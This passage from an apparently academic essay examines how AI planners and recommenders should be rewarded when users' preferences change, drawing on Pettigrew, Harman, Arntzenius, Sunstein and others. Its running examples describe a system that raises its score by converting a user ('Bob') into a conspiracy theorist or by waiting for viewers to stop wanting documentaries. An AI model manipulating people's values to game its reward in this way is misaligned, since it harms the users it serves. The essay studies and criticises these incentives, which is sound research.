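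The researchers also followed the patients for a median of 5.3 years to see who came back for another colonoscopy. About half did, and the longer procedure increased the odds of returning by 41 per cent after adjustment for earlier colonoscopies, the reasons for the procedure and abnormal findings. That corresponds to return rates of roughly 46 per cent after the shorter procedure and 55 per cent after the longer one. The evidence for this effect is weaker (P = 0.038), but the effect matters more for health than a small difference in ranking.

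### From an overall rating to a reward function

None of these experiments involved a lasting change of preference. As far as anyone can tell, the students disliked pain just as much after the cold water as before it. The results don't show whether Bricker's man is right to despise his youthful goals, because he could remember every detail accurately and still judge those goals by new values. They therefore don't test the main reason for using final reward, which is that people's values improve.

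The experiments do test a way of collecting the scores. Under final reward, a student who still dislikes cold water gives the extra 30 seconds a negative score, so the long trial has the lower total, as temporal monotonicity requires. Problems arise when a designer collects one overall rating at the end and treats it as that total. A designer who accepts Velleman's objection may prefer such a rating to a sum, because it can reflect how events fit together. But people may also base the rating on a couple of vivid moments.

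A planner that maximises these ratings would have bad incentives even if it could never change anyone's values. Suppose patients' ratings follow the peak-end rule exactly, and compare three versions of a procedure, with invented pain levels:

| Procedure | Total pain (level × minutes) | Average of worst and last |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 minutes at level 6 | 120 | 6 |
| 20 minutes at level 6, then 10 at level 2 | 140 | 4 |
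| 5 minutes at level 6 | 30 | 6 |

The planner would choose the second version, which has the most pain, and would gain nothing by cutting the procedure from 20 minutes to 5. Real ratings give duration a little weight, so in practice the incentive would be weaker but in the same direction. A designer could reduce the problem by asking about separate parts of the episode or by reminding people how long each part lasted, since many of the students knew the durations but didn't use them. Neither change would help in Bob's case, because his scores as a conspiracy theorist are sincere and may involve no error of memory.

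The two problems can also be hard to tell apart. If a gentler ending makes a patient rate the whole procedure more favourably, a learner that doesn't model memory may record a change in θ, although only her summary of the past has changed.

The colonoscopy trial makes the conflict between initial and final standpoints a practical question. Kahneman and colleagues ask whether a doctor may add a period of milder pain if its only benefit is a better memory. They expect that few patients would agree to this beforehand, but their results suggest that most patients who had been through both versions would choose the longer one again. We usually trust a choice based on experience more than one based on a description. Here, however, the experienced choice may come from a faulty way of evaluating the past, and the researchers think there may be no simple answer to which preference should prevail.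 If the better memory also brings people back for a test they need, the doctor has a separate reason to add the extra time, and patients could weigh that reason in advance.

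## Objections to judging past choices by present preferences

Bricker's man, who despises the goals of his youth, judges them by values he did not hold at the time. Final reward scores the choices he made at twenty entirely by this later judgment. Philosophers have raised several objections to this that apply even if he remembers his youth accurately.

### Three questions about a past choice

"Was it a mistake?" can be about whether the choice was rational, given what the person knew and valued at the time. It can also be about whether the choice turned out well, or whether he may now be glad of it, that is, prefer what happened to what would have happened otherwise.

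Whether someone chose well and whether they are later glad of the choice often have different answers. Someone who insures her house against fire chooses sensibly even if it never burns down. A man who misses a train by dawdling and meets his future wife on the platform may be glad that he missed it without thinking that he was right to dawdle.

In the formal model, the first question is about the expected value of a policy at step 0, and the second is about the trajectory that actually happened. The third compares that trajectory with an alternative, from the standpoint the person has now. A planner who uses final reward answers the first question from the standpoint of the third, before any of the events have happened.

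Even then, final reward does not measure whether she will be glad, because it scores each course of events from the frame of mind that course leads to. Whether she is glad depends on how she compares the two courses from a single frame of mind. The woman in the earlier example scores being left alone 5 points above being influenced in both frames of mind. Over a single step, influencing her gives the higher final reward, because she then scores the step at 20 instead of 5. But she won't be glad of it, since in her new frame of mind she scores being left alone at 25.

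### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide what to do by imagining how they will feel about it later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that the next day she would be glad to have worked, and concluded that she should work. This looks like good reasoning, but a fourteen-year-old girl could reason the same way about having a baby. She would love the child and be glad that he existed, yet most people think she should wait.

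Harman sets out the reasoning in steps, which come to this:

1. In the future I will be glad that I made choice C, and my gladness will be reasonable and not due to misleading evidence.
2. If someone reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something to be true, and that she will be in no worse a position to judge facts or values, then she should prefer it now.
3. It follows that I ought to prefer C already.
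4. So C is what I ought to choose.

The first premise is sometimes false. A drug might lead someone to make terrible choices and be delighted with them, or an expedition might turn up misleading evidence that it had been worth the expense. The premise also assumes that she has already decided on C. Until then, she can only say that she will be glad of C if she chooses it.

Harman calls the second premise Reflection for Desires, after a similar principle about beliefs. On that principle, if I know that I will reasonably believe something tomorrow, when I am at least as well informed as today, it seems I should believe it now. Harman thinks the principle about beliefs may hold because in forming beliefs we always aim at the truth, which stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, partly because the people we love change. She therefore rejects the second premise, and the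 fourteen-year-old's case is one of her counterexamples.

The step from 3 to 4 seems safe for someone deciding about her own life, because the preference already takes account of everything she should care about. When somebody else plans for her, the step also needs the premise that the planner should do whatever she ought to prefer.

Harman still thinks that the reasoning about the paper is good. Things will go better if she works, which is why she should work and also why she will be glad she did. Her future gladness is evidence that she should work, but it doesn't make working the right choice. Such evidence can be defeated, for example if the gladness will come from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have become. Final reward requires the stronger claim that later approval itself makes a plan best. That "I'll be glad I did it" works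 as reasoning in ordinary cases therefore gives final reward little support.

### New information and new values

Suppose a friend who shares your beliefs and your values learns something that he isn't allowed to tell you. He can only advise you what to do, and you should surely take his advice. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, uses this thought to argue that people should defer to their better-informed later selves. He names a more general principle after Edith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing. Piaf's maxim is that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. Its formal version, Desire Reflection, says that the desirability of X for a person now must equal her present expectation of its desirability for her later:

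$$\text{Des}_{t_1}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{t_1}\big[\text{Des}_{t_2}(X)\big]$$

Someone whose desires will foreseeably reverse seems open to exploitation. Suppose you are due to get orange juice in two days. Today you would pay 10 cents to switch to coffee, but you know that tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to switch back. A merchant can take 20 cents from you and still bring you orange juice. You could avoid this by refusing the first trade, but Arntzenius still finds something worrying about having such desires.

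The principle allows tastes to change. As a note in *No Regrets* explains, you can like bananas better today and know that you will like oranges better tomorrow. But the principle rules out preferring, today, to get a banana for tomorrow's lunch when you know that tomorrow morning you will prefer to get an orange.

However, the friend in the argument shares your values, so his case supports deferring only to a later self who has learned something. If he had joined a cult since you last spoke, you would have much less reason to take his advice. Arntzenius relies only on deference to a better-informed self in his paper, using a weaker principle that forbids just the reversals that new evidence alone would produce.

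The same distinction underlies an objection to final reward. Hindsight can correct someone's beliefs and so help her better answer the question she faced when she chose, but if her values have changed, she is answering a different question. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, mentions an enthusiastic meat-eater who comes to love salad and despise meat, partly through learning and partly through a real change of preference. If he has learned that salads taste better than he expected, his earlier self would have wanted to know. But if he has stopped caring about the taste of steak, his earlier self can reply that he did care about it. Final reward treats both changes alike because θ covers beliefs as well as values.

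The best reply is that some changes of value are a kind of learning. Agnes Callard develops this idea in *Aspiration* (2018). A student might take a music appreciation class although she can't yet hear much in the music. She regards her present grasp of the music's value as defective and hopes to come to value it properly. If she succeeds, she will better understand what she was trying to achieve, so it seems right to give her later judgement of the class more weight.

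This defence applies to people who were already trying to acquire the values they ended up with, but Bob was not trying to become a conspiracy theorist. Diana may have hired her trainer because she wanted to become someone who enjoys exercise, but her four scores don't show whether she did. To tell whether someone aspired to their new values or was converted to them, a planner has to look at what the person wanted beforehand, and final reward gives that no weight.

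### Approval that a choice produces for itself

If the fourteen-year-old waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties, love him, and be glad that she waited. So she will be glad of whichever choice she makes. If she should do whatever she will later be glad she did, then she should both have a baby now and not have one now.

Bob is in the same position when the system runs for one step. If it shows him the videos, he then scores what happened at 100 and the alternative at −100. If it leaves him alone, he scores what happened at 10 and the alternative at −100. He approves of whichever course the system has taken, so the system can't use his approval to choose between them.

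Harman argues that someone in this situation can still choose wrongly. The girl's life will go so much better if she waits that having a baby now would be unreasonable. Harman also rejects the suggestion that a person should choose the option she would be more strongly glad of. Her counterexample is a mother of four who can barely make ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will find the thought of his not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad of her good sense. On this suggestion, she should have the child. The system should likewise convert Bob, because he would prefer what happened by 200 points if he became a conspiracy theorist, compared with 110 if the system left him alone.

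A stricter rule would say that a fact which depends on doing something can never justify doing it. Taken literally, this rule excludes far too much. I couldn't justify seeing a film by the fact that I would enjoy it, because my enjoyment depends on my seeing it. Harman also suspects that the rule fails to exclude some bad reasoning. There might be an action that someone ought to take, but that she would reasonably regret if she took it and be glad to have avoided if she didn't. She would then prefer to have avoided it whatever she did, so the rule wouldn't exclude that preference, even though it would be a bad guide. Harman isn't sure that such cases exist. She considers an action that leads to the person's own torture, but if the torture were needed to save her child, it is hard to see how she could reasonably regret the action.

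A defender of later judgement might say that an attitude's origin doesn't make it worthless, since almost any good education helps to form the values by which pupils later approve of it. This is true, but it shows only that people who approve of how they were treated may have been treated well. If Bob's recommender and a good music teacher both make people grateful to them, something other than the gratitude has to distinguish the two.

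Later approval would be more informative if it did not depend on the choice. Harman discusses the principle that a person should do something if she would later reasonably prefer to have done it, whether or not she did, provided her judgement has not got worse. None of Harman's main cases contradicts this principle, but it would fail if there are reasonable aversions of the kind just described. For a planner, it resembles the requirement that a policy be best from every reachable standpoint. It does not settle what Bob should do.

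### Attachment to what a choice brought about

The young mother's gladness isn't a mistake. Parfit comments that it is reasonable for her not to regret having her child, even though things would have been better if she had waited. Harman attributes this to her love for someone who did not exist when she chose. That love makes it reasonable for her to prefer a world with him in it, but she didn't have it before she conceived, so it could not have given her a reason to conceive.

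Critics could reply that love has distorted her view, and that she should prefer whatever she knows to be better. Harman thinks this demands too much. Her hardest case is a couple who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. Twenty years later, deafness has shaped their son's friendships, interests and character, and they are glad that he is who he is. Harman thinks this is reasonable even if his life and theirs would have gone better with the implant. She assumes that it is considerably worse to be deaf, which she acknowledges is controversial. To reject Reflection for Desires, she needs only the weaker claim that the parents were not required to prefer leaving the baby deaf.

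In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) gives a version in which the better choice is harder to dispute. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. Once she has a child, she will prefer having that child to having any other, whatever his prognosis, but that future preference is a bad reason not to wait.

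A person's attachment to their own life can work the same way. Robert Merrihew Adams, in a 1979 essay on existence and self-interest, discusses Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy. She might have had a happier life if she had kept them, but that life would not have included the work and friendships she came to care about. Adams thinks she could reasonably be glad of the life she had.

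Bernard Williams goes further in "Moral Luck", suggesting that the outcome can sometimes justify a choice. He imagines a painter, loosely modelled on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. Williams argues that only success could justify this, and the painter can't know in advance whether he will succeed. If he turned out to lack the talent, his choice would have been unjustified. But if an injury on the voyage ended his career, nobody would learn whether the project was sound. A defender of final reward could say that some plans can be judged only from the end.

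But Williams's painter stakes his choice on a particular achievement, not on later approving of himself. A bad painter who became convinced of his own genius would approve of himself just as much, and would score just as highly under final reward.

R. Jay Wallace (2016), in his *Replies* to critics, names "Moral Luck" as the starting point for his book on regret, *The View from Here* (2013). Wallace thinks people can be unable to regret an action and still believe it was unjustified at the time. He argues that to affirm what we now love, we must also affirm the past conditions that were necessary for it, which he calls the affirmation dynamic. This can commit people to affirming things that are objectively lamentable, including serious wrongs without which the people they love would never have existed.

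This conclusion is uncomfortable, and a review in the London Review of Books calls *The View from Here* "occasionally outrageous". According to *Can we intend the past*, Wallace thinks that love involves something like a willingness to bring about the conditions on which its object depended. One difficulty, suggested by that article's title, is that nobody can now bring about what has already happened. A mother may be unable to wish that the war in which she met her husband had never happened, yet be unwilling, even in imagination, to start it. If so, affirmation is a weaker attitude than Wallace supposes.

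Wallace distinguishes being unable to regret a choice from having been justified in making it. Under final reward, this distinction is lost because the score given by the mother who loves her son counts as a reason for the girl to conceive.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made the fox the standard example of adaptive preferences, which people form in response to what is available to them. Elster objects to measuring how well people are doing by whether such preferences are satisfied. The fox's contentment is a poor reason to say that he lost nothing by going without the grapes.

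A planner under final reward can raise its score without changing what it provides if people's preferences change instead. For example, a video service could stop offering documentaries and wait for its viewers to stop wanting them. Looking back, the viewers would not count the years without documentaries as a loss.

Donald Bruckner replies in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many preferences of this kind are rational. Someone who is too short for professional basketball and comes to prefer coaching has adapted to her options, but it would be strange to tell her that her love of coaching doesn't count. Bruckner's test is whether the person herself endorses the preference. The coach can acknowledge how her preference arose and still keep it, whereas the fox would presumably be embarrassed to learn why he thinks the grapes are sour.

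Elizabeth Barnes has likewise criticised the view that a deaf person who prefers her life to a hearing one must merely have adapted to a worse situation. Harman agrees that the preference need not be misguided, but argues that it doesn't show that being deaf is as good as being able to hear, because it can be reasonable to prefer the traits that made us who we are even if they are worse to have.

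Bruckner's test is sensible for deciding which preferences a person should act on now. It is less helpful for judging the process that produced them, because a thorough enough process can also produce the endorsement. Bob the conspiracy theorist might reflect on how he came to his views and conclude that the system had helped him see the truth. The planner would also need to know whether Bob would have endorsed the process beforehand, or whether he would still endorse his new views after some time away from the videos. In the toy example, he loses those views as soon as the system stops.

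### A standpoint that will pass

A person may think differently about her past next year than she does today. Harman discusses an example from Parfit in which a patient faces either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday she would choose the Sunday operation. On Sunday morning she wakes up unable to remember whether she had the operation the day before. She hopes she had the more painful one on Saturday, because then it would be over.

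If the patient's Sunday preference determined what she should have chosen on Thursday, she should have chosen more pain. Harman thinks the Sunday preference may be reasonable but does not apply to Thursday's choice. The patient's values did not change between the two days, and her preference reversed only because her position in time changed.

One could reply that people can only judge from the present. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) defends the view that a person has a reason to do something only if it fulfils one of her current desires or is a means to fulfilling one. Thomas Nagel had objected with the example of someone who now wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow but will no longer want to by then. Her present desire seems a poor reason to arrange to have one.

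Like the present-aim theory, however, this view supports the desires people have when they choose, and at step 0 those belong to θ₀, not θ_H. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, holds that a person's future reasons sometimes have authority in her present deliberation. That would justify giving θ_H some weight, but final reward gives it all the weight, even over years when the person didn't have those preferences.

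### Nudges and the "as judged by themselves" test

Governments already face a version of this problem when they use nudges. A nudge presents a choice in a way that steers people towards one option without removing the others, such as through a reminder, a warning or a default. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote in *Nudge* (2008) that their aim was to make choosers better off, as judged by the choosers themselves. But a nudge can change the preferences people use to make that judgment.

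Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, begins with cases in which people want a result beforehand and are glad of it afterwards, so it doesn't matter when we ask whether they are better off. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but forgets, so his doctor texts him. Ted wants to give up smoking and does so after the government puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets.

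Other cases are harder. Jonathan enjoys talking on his phone while driving, until vivid warnings convince him that it is too dangerous. He is glad to have stopped, although he had no wish to stop before. Mary prefers whichever health plan she is automatically enrolled in, whether it is a cheap plan with limited cover or an expensive one with better cover. Whichever default the government chooses, she will say that she is better off.

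Sunstein accepts that the test can't choose between Mary's two plans and that some direct inquiry into her welfare is needed, but he thinks the test still rules some things out. If a cafeteria moves the salads to the front and a customer who starts eating them dislikes them, the nudge fails the test. He acknowledges that this may not be entirely comforting, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

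The economist Robert Sugden (2018) objects that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of "as judged by themselves". Collins raises a related objection in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*. In the example, a patient named Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he would lose without it. Shortly before the operation, he might read a medical website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. His preference may never have settled, in which case the result of the "as judged by themselves" test depends on which description he heard or read last.

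Transformative experiences are another problem for the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, these change someone in two ways. She learns what the experience is like, which she could learn only by having it, and her core preferences or goals change. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test gives no unique answer for such experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. They think considering welfare might settle the matter, despite serious questions about whether the values involved can be compared.

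Pettigrew, who responds to an earlier version of their argument, objects that Thaler and Sunstein's test gives wrong answers. He imagines a man who prefers to remain child-free. The government nudges him into adopting, he bonds with the child, and he is now glad of the nudge. The test therefore approves the nudge. The man would still be glad of it if he had full information and no biases, because his love for the child is not an error.

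An obvious repair is to require his approval both before and after the nudge. This blocks the nudge, since he doesn't want to adopt beforehand. But Pettigrew has a second case in which the repaired test fails. He gives these numbers for the two men:

| Standpoint | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Happy parent, after not adopting | 12 | 8 |
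| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |
| Unhappy parent, after not adopting | 120 | 128 |

The unhappy parent slightly prefers adopting both before and after he does it, so he would approve of the nudge at both times. But adopting makes him value his life far less, whatever it contains, and Pettigrew thinks he would do better to remain child-free and live with a slight regret. Remaining child-free also scores higher on final reward, at 120 compared with 12 for the parent. A person can therefore be glad of a choice that scores worse on final reward, just as the woman who was influenced for one step could regret a choice that scored better.

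Pettigrew's own test keeps the requirement of approval before and after, but changes what counts as approval. Each self's valuation of a whole life is a "local" utility. The person should decide by a "global" utility, which is a weighted average of the local utilities of all the selves he would have in that life. (The next section examines the general theory.) Suppose that before adopting, each man gives his present self three times as much weight as his future self. The global utilities are:

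$$\text{Happy parent: } \tfrac34(8)+\tfrac14(128)=38 \quad\text{against } 12 \text{ for remaining child-free}$$

$$\text{Unhappy parent: } \tfrac34(128)+\tfrac14(12)=99 \quad\text{against } 120 \text{ for remaining child-free}$$

The new test forbids nudging the unhappy parent but allows nudging the happy one, provided that after adopting he gives his current self more weight than his past self. This is surprising, because Pettigrew introduced this kind of nudge as an example of one that seemed illegitimate. With these numbers, adopting comes out ahead if the happy parent's future self gets only a little more than one thirtieth of the weight, because his later delight is so much greater than his present reluctance. Pettigrew can reply that a man who decides on behalf of all his selves should want to adopt, whatever his local preference.

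The result also depends on a common scale. If we subtract 105 from both of the happy parent's scores after adopting, he still prefers being a parent by 124 points, but the global utility of adopting falls to 11.75, just below 12, and the nudge becomes illegitimate. As with Bob, subtracting a constant reverses the verdict without changing what the person prefers in any frame of mind.

The government would also have to find out what weights the man gives to his various selves. Pettigrew suggests looking at what the man says, how he has chosen before, and how similar people choose. If the man hasn't settled on any weights, the government needs strong evidence that he would settle on ones that favour the nudge. Pettigrew fears that without this condition governments could shape their citizens' ends, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He notes that a popular account of autonomy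 wouldn't rule this out, because it counts people as autonomous if they endorse their ends on reflection, and the new parent does endorse his. Pettigrew thinks the nudge is wrong because of the power of whoever is doing the nudging. This concern applies at least as much to a company that chooses what millions of people watch as to a library cafeteria.

### How far the objections reach initial and real-time reward

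Initial reward never judges old choices by new values, so a planner can't gain by producing approval for its own plan. But the planner can't use hindsight either. If the meat-eater's first scores reflect a mistaken belief that all salads are dull, the planner will keep serving him steak after he has learned better. The initial preferences θ₀ may also be the result of earlier influence. If a company converted Bob last month and starts a new plan today, it would be scoring the plan by approval that it had produced itself. Adaptive preferences raise a similar problem, since someone who has had few options all her life may start with very modest wishes.

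Every standpoint is temporary, and this counts against initial reward as much as against final reward, since one day's mood at the start could govern a forty-year plan. Attachment causes a different problem for initial reward. The fourteen-year-old's future love for her child gives her no reason to conceive, but once the child exists, that love gives everyone a reason to keep them together. A planner who uses initial reward would still count the child as a negative, unless the girl's original scores already allowed for this.

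Under real-time reward, a person scores only the current step, so no one judges past choices. The total leaves out the mother's gladness that she conceived, but it includes her daily delight in her son, and a planner with a long enough horizon can count eighteen years of that delight as a reason for the girl to have him now. Approval produced by the choice is therefore as serious a problem as under final reward, except that the planner must first accept low scores at the steps where the person still objects. Adaptive preferences also raise the total, since the viewers who no longer miss documentaries report no dissatisfaction on any evening.

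Real-time reward best answers the objection that every standpoint is temporary, because it uses each standpoint to score only the period when it is held. But the planner influences how long each standpoint is held, and it can keep Bob a conspiracy theorist for almost the whole plan.

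## Combining standpoints, or privileging one

Initial, final and real-time reward all score each step from a single standpoint. One alternative is to ask several selves to evaluate the life as a whole and combine their answers. Another is to privilege one standpoint for a better reason than that it comes first or last.

The most developed theory of how to combine standpoints is the Aggregate Utility Solution, which Pettigrew defends in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He came to the problem through struggling for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He would dislike much about being a parent, but he had watched friends' values change when they became parents, and his own might change too.

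### Keeping a single utility function

Before combining standpoints, Pettigrew considers and rejects three ways of managing with one utility function. The simplest is to deny that utilities change. In one of his examples, a pension scheme offers Erik a trip to a white-knuckle theme park at ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. We could say that he will always value enjoyment, but that the rides will no longer provide it. This kind of explanation is much less natural for Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician because she valued the emotional side of life. She no longer values it, and wants to study particle physics.

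A second approach uses higher-order utilities, which score ways of valuing things. For example, Giang values seriousness and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time, but he wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Perhaps he should choose by that wish. However, such wishes can change too, and then he again has two standpoints to choose between. In a 2021 review of Pettigrew's book, David Strohmaier suggests that higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages Pettigrew gives them, especially since they come up again later.

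On the third approach, there is one true utility function, and people's changing values are changing opinions about it. Pettigrew finds this kind of objectivism implausibly strong. To settle Aneri's choice between the police and conservation work, the true function would have to fix exactly how much conformity is worth compared with self-direction. A weaker objectivism might rule out cruelty but still permit many trade-offs between those two values. Joining the police could then move Aneri from one permitted trade-off to another, and she would still face the question of which one to use in making her decision.

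### What the selves contribute

Pettigrew therefore treats a person as a collective of selves with different values. The present self makes decisions for the collective until it hands that power to the next self. He does not claim the idea is new and mentions Hume, some interpretations of the Buddhist doctrine of anattā, and the feminist philosophers Jean Grimshaw and Seyla Benhabib.

The collective could pool its members' rankings of the options, but rankings leave out how much each self cares, and majority votes on them can go round in circles. It could pool each self's overall evaluation of each option, but those evaluations depend partly on beliefs, and a younger self's beliefs may be out of date. Pettigrew pools the utilities of outcomes and combines them with the person's current probabilities. As Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains,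 he uses only current probabilities because defensible ones already take the others into account. If Uᵢ(o) is the local utility of outcome o for self i, the global utility of o and the value of an option a are

$$U_G(o)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,U_i(o), \qquad V(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U_G(o)$$

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1 and the sum covers the selves the person has in that outcome. Pettigrew takes utilities to measure how much a self really values something. On a rival interpretation, they are only a mathematical summary of consistent preferences.

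His argument for a weighted average combines a principle of minimal mutilation, roughly that pooling should distort the selves' values no more than necessary, with a dominance argument. A small example shows the geometry behind arguments of this kind. Suppose one self scores two outcomes at 0 and 10, and another scores them at 10 and 0. If we plot each pair of scores as a point on a plane, a compromise that scores both outcomes at 10 is 10 units from each self's point, while the equal average (5, 5) is only about 7.1 units from each. For any point that is not a weighted average of the selves' points, some weighted average is closer to all of them. The argument depends on straight-line distance being the right measure of distortion, and it doesn't determine which weighted average to choose.

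### Social choice among selves

Social choice theory, which studies how groups should decide, offers another argument for adding utilities. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, model a planner whose choices change the preferences of a group's members. Each state of their MDP is a profile, which lists every member's utility function at that moment. The reward R(U, x) scores alternative x when the profile is U. Their main result uses four axioms:

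- Pareto: if every member scores x above y, then R does too.
- Independence: how R ranks x and y depends only on the members' scores for x and y.
- Unit comparability: the ranking stays the same if we multiply everyone's scores by one positive number, or add a different constant to each member's scores.
- Anonymity: the ranking stays the same if members swap utility functions.

If R satisfies all four, it ranks the alternatives within each profile by the sum of the members' utilities.

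We can apply this result to one person by treating her selves as the members and whole lives as the alternatives. The Pareto axiom is then attractive, since she seems to have no reason to choose a life that all her selves think worse. Anonymity is harder to accept because it forbids giving the present self extra weight, which Pettigrew allows. The result also assumes a fixed list of members who each score every alternative, but Blandine the musician and Blandine the physicist will never both exist.

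The axioms do not justify adding up scores over time, so Kulkarni and Neth separately assume that the value of a policy is the reward at this step plus the discounted expected value of what follows. If the group has one member and R is his own utility, maximising this value means maximising real-time reward with discounting. Because the axioms compare alternatives only within a profile, R can add a different constant in each profile and still satisfy all four. These constants can determine whether the system converts Bob. Kulkarni and Neth state that R must be a single increasing function of the sum, but their axioms do not guarantee this.

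Kulkarni and Neth also argue that one familiar principle fails when preferences change. David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia, who had studied the same kind of model, held that an organisation should not choose an option if all its members prefer another at that point. But if everyone prefers x to y today, and x probably leads to low rewards later and y to high ones, the best long-run policy may be to choose y. This argument is convincing if the members' preferences concern only the present step, as when a group of patients all dislike an injection. It is less convincing if their preferences already cover the consequences. The woman in the earlier example who scored inaction 5 points above influence in both frames of mind was comparing whole plans, so the later steps give a planner no new reason to overrule her.

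### Blandine's three selves

On the same day, Blandine's friends ask her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. Suppose her selves score the two lives as follows, with invented numbers on a common scale:

| Self | Life in the band | Life in physics |
|---|---:|---:|
| Past | 10 | 1 |
| Present | 2 | 8 |
| Future, in the life she chooses | 7 | 6 |

The last row belongs to two possible people, since the musician scores only the musician's life here and the physicist only the physicist's. If both lives are certain to turn out as described, the global utilities depend only on the weights:

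| Past | Present | Future | Band | Physics | Better choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 | physics |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4.3 | 6.7 | physics |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 5.6 | 5.8 | physics |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 5.75 | 5.55 | band |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6.33 | 5 | band |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 6.5 | 6.2 | band |

If the present self has 40 per cent of the weight, the decision changes when the past self's share rises above 22.5 per cent. If the past self has no weight, Blandine should study physics unless her present self has less than a seventh of the weight. Values and beliefs are the same in every row.

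### Where the weights come from

Future selves get some weight because the decision affects them. Pettigrew compares this to a moral duty to other people, and thinks the present self may favour its own values a little, as voters may favour their own interests. A person can therefore rationally adopt a child she doesn't now want.

On Pettigrew's view, past selves have a claim on a decision if they made sacrifices from which the person now justly benefits. Suppose that Blandine went without holidays as a teenager to save for a career in music, and would now use that money to pay for her degree. Her younger self then has a claim on the decision that she wouldn't have if she had only daydreamed about being in a band. This view is more selective than one on which every past desire continues to count, and it could explain why an ambition for which someone sacrificed nothing seems to stop counting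 when it fades.

Pettigrew also uses Parfit's idea of psychological connectedness, giving a self more weight the more it shares the present self's memories and values. According to Burri, this weighting is meant to guard against alienation and to keep people reasonably steadfast, so that they do not drop their values as soon as another set would be easier to satisfy. One of Pettigrew's cases is Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do this now but knows he will want to keep the money when he retires. Pettigrew thinks he should commit it, because Fernando is more closely connected to his present self than to his retired self.

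### Whole lives and single steps

Each of Pettigrew's selves scores a whole outcome, including the parts that other selves live through. If a self's score for a life is the sum of its scores for the steps, then his theory gives every cell in a column of the grid the same weight:

$$U(\xi)=\sum_{k=0}^{H}\alpha_k\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_k}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Initial and final reward are special cases of column weighting, but no choice of column weights can reproduce real-time reward over two or more steps, because it uses a different column for each row. Pettigrew does not need the inner sum, since a self can judge a life as a whole. This lets him avoid Velleman's objection to adding up moments.

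For Bob, constant influence scores −100H from θ_natural and 100H from θ_influenced, while inaction scores 10H. If α is the weight of his unconverted self, influence does better when

$$-100H\alpha+100H(1-\alpha)>10H$$

which simplifies to α < 0.45. H cancels out. If the first Bob keeps more than 45 per cent of the weight, the system leaves him alone however long the service runs.

This protection depends on how the planner counts selves. Suppose each step adds a new self, each converted self gets a tenth of the first Bob's weight, and the planner rescales the weights to add up to 1. The system leaves the first Bob alone at 12 steps, when he has about 45.5 per cent of the weight, but converts him at 13, when he has about 43.5 per cent. Weakly connected selves can together outweigh the present one if there are enough of them, unless the weights keep falling as the selves become more remote.

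### Criticisms of the aggregate theory

Burri's main objection is that the theory gives less practical guidance than Pettigrew wants. Rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1, which doesn't settle what Fernando should do. Connectedness favours giving to charity, but Burri imagines Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction. She would like to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits, and knows that when she retires she will prefer to give the money away. In her case, the same reasoning favours the portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable to give her values in retirement more weight because they are morally better. The theory allows this only because it allows nearly any weighting.

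Pettigrew anticipates much of this. He separates what rationality requires from what is reasonable, says his arguments about weights concern what is reasonable, and admits that they leave a good deal open. Ethics, too, rarely settles exactly how much weight to give other people. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better. This much guidance may be enough for someone deciding about her own life, but a company that plans for her has to put numbers in the formula, and in Blandine's case shifting five percentage points of weight from one self to another changes the answer.

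L. A. Paul and Sarah Moss raise a different problem. Someone facing a transformative experience may be unable to predict how her outlook would change, so she can't fill in the last row of a table like Blandine's. Pettigrew answers by dividing the outcomes more finely, which makes an unknown future utility one more uncertainty. If Aneri thinks it equally likely that police training would lead her to score police work at 2 or at 10, she can use an expected score of 6. Paul replies that choosing this way is inauthentic, since it may mean relying on statistics about other people instead of one's own understanding of the life in question. Moss replies that the person still lacks the knowledge she needs to act. A planner choosing for Aneri can probably accept the charge of inauthenticity, but it still needs reliable probabilities for what she will come to value.

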